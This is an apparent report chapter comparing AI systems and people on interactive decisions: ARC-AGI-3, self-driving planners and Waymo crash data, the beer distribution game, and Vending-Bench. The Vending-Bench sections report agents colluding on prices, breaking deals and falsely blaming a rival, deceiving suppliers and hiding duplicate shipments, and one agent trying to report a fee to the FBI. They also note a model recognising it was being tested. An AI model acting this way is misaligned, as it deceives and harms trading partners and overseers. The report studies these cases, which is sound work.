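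The foundation emphasises that people can solve every game, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. By its figures, people completely solved the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 players finished one game, while all 10 finished another. The private games are harder. A system that completes every level at the baseline rate therefore does much better than the average person in the study, but the study doesn't show how it compares with the best players.

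The comparison also favours AI in one respect, because the human players had no reason to save moves. They were paid about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, which encouraged them to finish quickly, and pressing a key is often quicker for a person than working out what it will do.

AI scores rose very quickly during 2026. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

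| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The March score was the highest of any leading model at the time. The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that OpenAI itself ran the adapted test of Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and for Claude in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

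A system that completed every level with 19% more actions than the baseline would score 70.3%, so a system with that score didn't necessarily fail 30% of levels. Because a level can score up to 115%, a system can fall short of the baseline on some levels and still score 100% overall. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

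GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on whether it kept its earlier reasoning. On the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less, about $26,000 against $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored above 98% at both effort levels. The model could evidently work out the games, but it sometimes failed to write down what it would need later. People keep their memories between moves, so the setup that preserves reasoning is arguably the fairer comparison. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts such a setup if every customer can use it and nobody designed it for the test.

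ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of events and plan its moves. This resembles search through a model the system built itself.

Developers may have trained their models on games similar to the private ones, even without access to them. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below the older Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. The person who runs Witness thinks these results are consistent with training on a particular type of game, although the test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

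The foundation's early tests had shown that such preparation might not carry over from one game to another. Researchers wrote special software to help Opus 4.6 play. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Purpose-built systems now do much better on games their developers haven't seen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

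ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system discovers unfamiliar rules, which someone entering a new market also has to do. Even if a system earned a perfect score without special preparation, that would not show that it could handle a changing world or would notice if the rules stopped applying two years later. Most of the games take a few minutes, and the player soon finds out whether a level is complete. Nothing changes until the player acts, and no opponent is trying to win.

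### Resets, fixed rules and cheap practice

Barak and Edelman attribute AlphaZero's success partly to the limited number of legal moves in board games and partly to resets, the ability to return to a position and try something else. Resets can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. For example, a puzzle lock might require ten correct choices in a row, with ten options each time and no feedback before the end. A random attempt has a one in ten billion chance of opening it. But a learner who can start just before the last choice will find the right option within ten attempts. She can then start one choice earlier and keep working backwards, which takes at most 100 attempts in total.

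Some ARC-AGI-3 games include an undo button. Players can also restart the current level but can't return to one they have completed, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). A restart counts as an action, so it lowers the score. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a system could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game in a 2025 preview. The foundation now stops a system once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human median. These limits make the 2026 scores better evidence of efficient learning than a victory after millions of games would be.

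Practice is most useful while the rules stay the same. Dota 2's publisher changed the game several times while OpenAI Five was training, and OpenAI adapted the existing network instead of starting again, so learned skill can evidently survive some changes. But OpenAI's engineers knew when the game had changed, while the baker may not know that her street has changed until her sales fall. OpenAI Five could also play the new version for years of game time before it met the champions.

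The largest difference is the amount of practice. Someone who played Dota 2 for ten hours a day over ten years would gather about four years of experience, less than a ten-thousandth of what OpenAI Five had. Practice has also become much cheaper. Sokota and colleagues (2025) spent a few thousand dollars training a program that plays the board game Stratego far better than the best people. However, cheaper computing does not shorten the wait for results from a real lease. If each lease takes five years to judge, a company that opened 100 branches a year would need about 400 years to gather the 40,000 results that the comparison of two opening moves required.

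Simulation could supply the missing practice if the simulated people behaved like real ones. Cicero's developers at Meta faced this problem because Diplomacy players have to cooperate as well as compete. A system that practises only with copies of itself can learn habits that people don't share, so the developers used records of human games to keep Cicero's play close to what people would do. Training a planner for the baker's decision in the same way would require records of how thousands of shopkeepers responded when a rival opened a second branch.

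## Self-driving cars: reacting in seconds and planning further ahead

Self-driving cars act among people who respond to them within a second or two, and most of their decisions succeed or fail almost at once. Their developers have huge records of how people behave on the road. Driving is therefore the best-measured case of AI making decisions in an environment that reacts to it, though most of these decisions have very short horizons.

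### Four time scales

A driver has less than a second to respond when a child runs into the road. At 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), a car that starts braking half a second late travels another 7.5 metres at full speed. A turn or a lane change takes several seconds, and a route takes minutes. The company that runs the cars makes decisions over days or longer, such as which districts to serve and when to install new software.

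*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) follows an engineering standard that divides driving functions into operational ones such as steering, tactical ones such as planning a manoeuvre, and strategic ones such as choosing destinations. The standard's "dynamic driving task" includes all the operational and tactical functions but none of the strategic ones. A taxi can therefore be called "fully autonomous" even if people make all the strategic decisions for its fleet.

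### An unprotected left turn

In countries that drive on the right, a car turning left has to cross the oncoming lane. The turn is "unprotected" if no signal stops oncoming traffic. Suppose the turn takes 4 seconds, the nearest oncoming car is 75 metres away, and the planner requires a safety margin of 2 seconds. The actual margin depends on how the oncoming driver reacts when she sees the car start to turn.

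| Oncoming driver's response | Arrives after | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 15 metres per second | 5.0 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Eases off to 12 | 6.3 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Speeds up to 18 | 4.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

A planner that treats her path as fixed uses only the first row, so the car waits. If every gap in the traffic lasts about 5 seconds, the car could be stuck until the road empties, even if most drivers would have slowed down for it. A human driver often edges forward and watches. If the oncoming car slows, he completes the turn, and if it doesn't, he stops short of its lane. The planner gives edging forward no value because it assumes other drivers won't respond.

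A planner that treats other drivers' paths as fixed can also be overconfident. Suppose the oncoming driver slows to 5 metres per second when she is 40 metres away, to let the car turn. She will then arrive in 8 seconds. If the car hesitates for 2 seconds, the old forecast still leaves 6 seconds for a turn that takes 4. But she may think the car has decided not to turn. If she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared just as the car starts its turn, she arrives about 3.5 seconds later, while the car is still in her lane.

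A good planner therefore needs a separate forecast for each of its options, such as P(her path | do(edge forward)) and P(her path | do(wait)). It can't assume that she will yield, because she may be looking at her phone. These are causal forecasts, like the ones a legislator needs about a new law, but the planner has the great advantage of seeing the response within a second or so, when it can still change its plan.

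### Copying a driver and driving well

Many planners learn by imitating recorded human driving, and open-loop tests measure how closely they match it. nuPlan, one of the main benchmarks, contains 1,300 hours of city driving. Its open-loop score depends on the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, as *CarPLAN* (2026) explains.

A planner can score well on such a measure and still drive terribly. For example, a planner that never brakes might be only 0.3 metres off the human driver's path in the 99 situations out of 100 where the human didn't brake either. In the remaining one, a pedestrian steps out, and the planner's path continues 10 metres past the point where the human stopped. Its average error is 0.4 metres, so it scores better than a planner that stops for the pedestrian but is always half a metre off.

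The nuScenes dataset consists of recorded drives that mostly go straight ahead. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that planners could match the best published results on it using only the car's own status, such as its speed and acceleration. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) reports that, on one common measure, a small network of this kind was on average 0.35 metres from the human path, compared with 0.66 metres for UniAD, a well-known system that works from camera images. A car needs information about its surroundings to drive safely, so the score evidently measures something other than driving ability.

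*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan's own results, reports that learned planners did best in the open-loop test, while simple rules did best in closed-loop tests, where the planner controlled the car. It attributes the learned planners' weaker closed-loop results to situations absent from the training data, which is the problem of accumulating error again. Dauner and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, also found that rules did well in closed-loop tests and that better imitation partly worsened closed-loop driving. They advised against using open-loop measures as the main indicator of a planner's quality.

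Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, generates several candidate plans with a standard formula for following traffic and picks the one with the best predicted score. Look points out that the planner had two advantages: its scoring formula closely resembles the benchmark's own, and it received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. A real car has to work out these positions from its sensors.

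Closed-loop scores can also mislead, even when they are reproducible. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reproduced PDM-Closed's published nuPlan scores to within 0.01 points. It also compared two versions of a learned planner. The version with added reinforcement learning had a higher overall score but also higher peaks of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which a passenger would feel.

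### Closed-loop results with recorded and reactive traffic

The nuPlan closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100. According to *Mosaic* (2026), it combines progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger, and a serious safety violation such as an at-fault collision reduces that scenario's score to zero. In the non-reactive version, other vehicles replay their recorded journeys. In the reactive version, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration according to its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead.

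The table includes scores that Look collected or measured, and newer scores from *RAD-LAD* (2026), *MISTY* (2026) and *ExecDiffuser* (2026). The ordinary set contains 1,118 scenarios, and the hard set consists of scenarios on which PDM-Closed performed poorly.

| Planner | Method | Ordinary, non-reactive | Ordinary, reactive | Hard, non-reactive | Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, 2023 | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
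| Diffusion Planner, 2025 | imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement, 2025 | imitation and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| CaRL, 2025 | reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| RAD, March 2026 | rules | – | – | – | 80.5 |
| MISTY with refinement, April 2026 | learned, then refined | – | – | 80.3 | 82.2 |
| ExecDiffuser, October 2026 | learned | – | 87.1 | – | 74.6 |
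| Look's best on nuPlan, November 2026 | rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, scores about 7 points lower on the ordinary set when the traffic can respond. A planner in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) drops further, from 93.0 to 84.1. Scores barely change for the rule-based planners and for CaRL, which learned through trial and error. The drops may therefore come from learning only by imitation, and don't seem to come from learning in general.

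*Towards learning-based planning* raises another possible explanation. Simple rule-based planners and the simulated drivers around them both use IDM or something like it, which may give the planners an unfair advantage in predicting the traffic.

The reactive version also tests much less than the left turn requires. An IDM driver brakes for a car in front of it but never mistakes hesitation for a refusal or speeds up to close a gap. On nuPlan, Look's planners assume that every other road user will keep a constant velocity, and the best of them still scored 90.4 in reactive traffic, so a planner can evidently get a high score without predicting how others will respond to it.

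The "hard" scenarios are also hard for PDM-Closed partly because it cannot change lanes or replan. *RAD-LAD* attributes RAD's lead of more than 5 points over PDM-Closed to its ability to do both. *ExecDiffuser* has a slightly higher average than PDM-Closed across six nuPlan settings (85.6 against 84.5) but scores lower in both reactive settings. It scored only 38.4 on interPlan, an extension of nuPlan that focuses on unusual situations with a lot of interaction.

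Look also ran a more realistic test called HUGSIM, which generates camera images from real drives and adds cars that stand in the way, approach head-on or steer at the vehicle being tested. The paper replaced UniAD's learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn and left the rest of UniAD unchanged. Nine scored higher than the original, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. One newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the result doesn't show that textbook planners are better in general.

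The textbook planner gained nothing against cars that steered at it. It compares each plan with a forecast of where the other cars will be, and the forecast doesn't change with the plan. This works for a parked car and often for an oncoming one. It probably fails against a car that steers at it because that car's path depends on the plan the planner chooses.

### Crash rates on real roads

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs the largest body of public evidence on how driverless cars compare with people. Its safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

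| Crash outcome | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |

The intervals here are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, about 3, 80 and 183, using the exact Poisson method that Waymo also uses. They account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Even at the top of its interval, the serious-injury rate would be far below the human rate. The largest reduction in injuries was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and the benchmark predicts 404. Some of the 404 would have involved left turns like the one above.

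Waymo weights the human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most and leaves out freeways. It also raises the human injury rate because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applied the same method to the first 56.7 million miles.

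The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body independent of Waymo, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

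The institute's researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes were serious enough to count, and the whole comparison is based on 64 of them. It also depends on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The institute concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

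### Comparison with an attentive driver

The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's researchers therefore built NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who always has her eyes on the danger. They based its response times on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, as *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* describes.

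*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested the model and Waymo's software in 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each conflict, another road user does something sudden. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while the model prevented 10 and removed 84%.

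The model driver is better than any real driver because it always pays attention. It also has an unusual advantage in choosing how to respond. Kusano and colleagues explain that the researchers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, then count whichever turned out best. However, a difference of two collisions in 16 is small, and Waymo's own staff did the study. Waymo (2022) announced the work in September 2022, so the results are for software more than four years old.

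The comparison also tests only the last few seconds. Scanlon and colleagues gave the model the same behaviour as Waymo's car up to the start of each conflict, so the comparison can't show which of them would have avoided the conflict in the first place. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor to the model, called ReD, which also simulates how a careful driver anticipates risks and slows down early. The announcement gives no results comparing Waymo's cars with ReD.

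### Remote assistance

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars send questions to remote human agents in ambiguous situations. An agent might confirm what an object is or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software controls steering and braking throughout, and it can reject the advice. Agents don't watch the cars between requests.

This division makes sense given the time scales. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the one-way delay is typically 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 15 metres per second, a car travels almost 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the agent then needs several seconds to look and answer. A remote agent therefore can't help with an emergency, but may be able to help a car that has already stopped.

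Other companies divide control between the vehicle and remote human agents differently. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its trucks will find a safe place to stop if no agent answers. Tesla told Markey's office that its agents can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help from remote agents. Seven companies refused to disclose this, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles a week.

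These staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how many requests remote staff answer. If each request took 30 seconds and no agent ever paused, 70 agents could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every 3 miles. The real rate is presumably lower, but the figures don't show by how much. Waymo's crash rates therefore describe cars and remote staff working together, and how much the staff contribute is unknown.

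### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer.

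Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the first traffic signals failed at about noon and that its cars coped for several hours. Around 5 p.m., requests to its agents rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

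A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the agents can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six minutes to reach an agent. Stopped cars also block others. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

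Each car's decision to wait was reasonable if an answer would come within seconds. The poor decision was in managing the fleet, where someone needed to anticipate that hundreds of cars would soon send the same request. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to tell the cars that a whole district has lost power.

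### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, but Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove on. Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and said the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

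The violations continued, and by January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24, including one on January 12 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The National Transportation Safety Board described the January 12 case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past the bus.

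The car had already done the right thing before a person's mistake undid it, so this case doesn't fit the idea that machines supply quick reactions and people supply judgement. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software will ignore dangerous advice. People on the scene did no better, as five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

Waymo's chief safety officer told Claims Journal that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (*Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The cars may be safer, but a low rate of violations isn't very reassuring if the same software error can recur in thousands of them. The NTSB's findings are still preliminary, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*,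 expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### What driving shows about decisions that take months

Waymo's record is strong evidence that an AI system can outperform the average person at a task where other people react to what it does. In driving, the system gets feedback from those reactions almost immediately and encounters similar situations millions of times. Neither is true of deciding to start a taxi service in a new city. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and the crash data don't test whether an AI would have chosen the cities or dates better than Waymo's managers did.

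Self-driving cars react in seconds, but some decisions about them take much longer to evaluate. Waymo's cars have had about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles, a distance the fleet takes more than five months to drive at 4 million miles a week. A manager relying on serious injuries alone might have to wait years to learn whether a software update had made the cars more dangerous. Waymo therefore tests new software in thousands of simulated conflicts and checks the simulations against results from a test track.

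Such substitutes work fairly well for emergency braking because engineers understand the physics and have many recordings of how people respond. But they can still miss a problem, as they did with the school buses. Waymo believed in November that it had fixed the software, until new violations on real streets showed that it hadn't. Someone planning a business has much weaker substitutes, since they can't test in advance how a rival will react over five years.

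The left turn does suggest a method that could work for slower decisions. A driver who edges forward learns how others will respond while she can still stop. Before signing a ten-year lease, the baker could rent a market stall on the same street for three months and see whether her rival cuts his prices. She still wouldn't know how he might respond to a permanent shop, but if he did cut his prices, she would have committed to only three months' rent.

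## Running a simulated company: results for people and AI agents

A simulation can compress years of a company's decisions into an afternoon. For decades, researchers have used simulated companies, towns and emergencies to study how people make decisions. People often do badly in these simulations when feedback arrives late, so an AI agent can sometimes match them without being good at the task.

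### The beer distribution game

In the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Drinkers buy from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews the beer. Each player starts with 12 cases in stock. Every simulated week, players receive incoming beer, ship what their customer has ordered, carry any shortfall over to the next week, and decide how much to order. An order takes about two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes about two more to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1.

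The players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what drinkers buy. Drinkers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end.

John Sterman of MIT analysed 11 games with 44 players in a 1989 paper. The teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a simple ordering rule:

| Position | Players' average cost | Cost under the benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|
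| Retailer | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | $2,028 | $204 |

Sterman gave the rule the settings that worked best for this pattern of demand, so it had the benefit of hindsight. But the players also made a consistent mistake, which probably explains much of the gap. Their orders roughly followed the formula

order = expected demand + α × (target stock − current stock − β × beer on order)

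with a minimum of zero. Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the weight the player gives to beer already on order. β should be 1, because that beer will arrive. The players' average was 0.34.

The baker could make the same mistake with flour. Suppose she is six sacks short, her supplier takes three weeks to deliver, and she tries to make up the whole shortage every week. If she ignores the flour already on order, she orders six extra sacks a week for three weeks and ends up with 18 when she needed six. With a β of 0.34, she orders 6, then 4, then 2.6, which is still more than double what she needed. She then stops ordering for a while, and her supplier may think demand has collapsed.

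In the game, these errors grow from one player to the next. Drinkers bought four more cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by an average of 28 before they peaked. Afterwards, most players guessed that drinkers' demand had gone up and down, although the players had caused the swings themselves.

### What practice improves

Practice helps people with such tasks, but it doesn't seem to correct this kind of mistake. In a 1993 study by Mark Paich and Sterman, people repeatedly played a simulation in which they launched a new product and managed it through a boom until the market was full. Their average results improved, but stronger feedback effects in the market, such as word of mouth, harmed their results as much after practice as before. The players had learned better settings for their decisions without learning how the market worked.

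The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delays with a simulated forest fire, in which people commanded fire crews from a distance. In 1991, he and Robert Allard found that late reports from the crews made the results much worse. The commanders could have compensated by letting the crews act on their own judgement, but they seldom did.

Dietrich Dörner's research group had 48 people each act as mayor of a simulated town, Lohhausen, for ten simulated years. The mayors' success had little to do with their intelligence test scores, which seems to support Barak and Edelman's doubts about the value of intelligence in leadership. However, a 2015 analysis that pooled many later studies of complex problem-solving found a moderate correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance, which suggests that intelligence does help in such tasks.

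Language models have played the beer game too. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025) that AI agents cut costs by up to 67% compared with teams of students. If those students did as badly as Sterman's players, the best agents' costs would still have been more than three times the benchmark. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, found that the models also amplified swings in orders along the supply chain, some more than others.

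### Uncertainty, risk and changing rules

Psychologists have simpler tests that separate the difficulties a manager faces. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three of these tests to five language models and to 360 people at two Chinese universities. The people were 19 years old on average, and each took one test, with 120 people per test.

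| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Choose from four decks of cards over 80 rounds. Two decks pay more at once but lose money in the long run. | All five models beat people. |
| Risk | Guess whether a coin is under a red or a blue box, knowing how many there are of each, and bet part of the score. | Three models beat people, GPT-4o matched them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. |
| Changing rules | Match cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changes without notice after eight correct answers in a row. | Four models beat people, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. |

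The risk result depends on what counts as good play. The study's ideal strategy always bets 95% of the score on the more numerous colour, because this gives the highest expected score. The two top-scoring models came close, betting about 90% whatever the odds. Suppose a player starts with 100 points and plays ten rounds, each with six boxes of one colour and four of the other, and wins six rounds. Betting 95% each time leaves 0.03 points, while betting 25% leaves 121. The expected score from betting 95% is high only because of rare long winning streaks. People bet less when the odds were worse, and a business owner who can go bankrupt should do the same.

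The card-matching result is better evidence about how people and models respond to change. Most of the models made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by answering at random, while people made more random errors. The test makes change easy to notice, because players know the rule may change and learn after every card whether they were right.

All five models date from between mid-2024 and April 2025. No repeat with models from 2026 seems to have appeared.

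### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in business, gives them a longer task. In its original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, an agent ran a simulated vending machine. It started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. According to The Decoder, a run took about 2,000 interactions and five to ten hours.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. The human baseline was $844, but it came from one person who played once, so it can't show how well people do in general or how well experienced shopkeepers would do. Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In one run, the agent wrongly concluded that its business had closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

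Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, again starts with $500, and scores the agent on its final bank balance. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the new version is harder because suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and deliveries may come late. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before getting an order specification and then found that the supplier had closed. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

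The table combines the leaderboard with scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Spread on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not given |
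| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | not given |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with just over $8,000, so the top score nearly doubled in about seven months. But each average comes from only five or six runs. The $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is far smaller than the spread of either model's results, so their order could easily change in another set of runs. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is more likely to be real.

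Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A low score may therefore reflect how a model behaves when it knows it is being tested. Remembering how the simulation works could also raise a model's score.

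Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, or about $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of that, so there is room for improvement. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the estimate as what a strong human strategy could reach and concludes that the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But nobody measured how well a person, such as a good shopkeeper, would do in the same simulation.

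The dec ​isions in a simulated year also have shorter horizons than the year's length suggests. The agent sees its sales every day, so it can judge most prices within days and most orders within weeks. The hard part is staying organised over thousands of such decisions. That matters in business, but it is more like the baker's weekly work than her choice about the lease.

### Agreeing on prices and breaking the agreement

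In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, so each agent's environment reacts to its choices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in August 2026. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones.

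According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, though Sol had broken it first. Over six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

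Whether such a move pays depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them. At $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. An agent that undercuts the others by a cent sells all 90 for a day and makes $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If its rivals then match its price, each machine makes $19.20 a day, and the slightly lower profit takes months to cancel the gain. If they start a price war that lowers the price to $1.60, each makes $3 a day, and the gain is gone within three days. An agent that looked only at the next day's sales would undercut in both cases.

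In September, Andon Labs ran four more games with Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. These agents didn't collude, and all three ended with less money on average than they had earned alone. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games. All three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. A real supplier who discovered this might refuse to deal with the shop for years. Most of that lost business would fall outside a one-year test, so the test may reward behaviour that would be a bad long-term strategy.

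The agents also knew they were in a simulation, and no people took part in these contests. The contests show that current models can respond to rivals' prices within a day, but not whether a model would do better than a person against a rival who remembers how it behaved last year.
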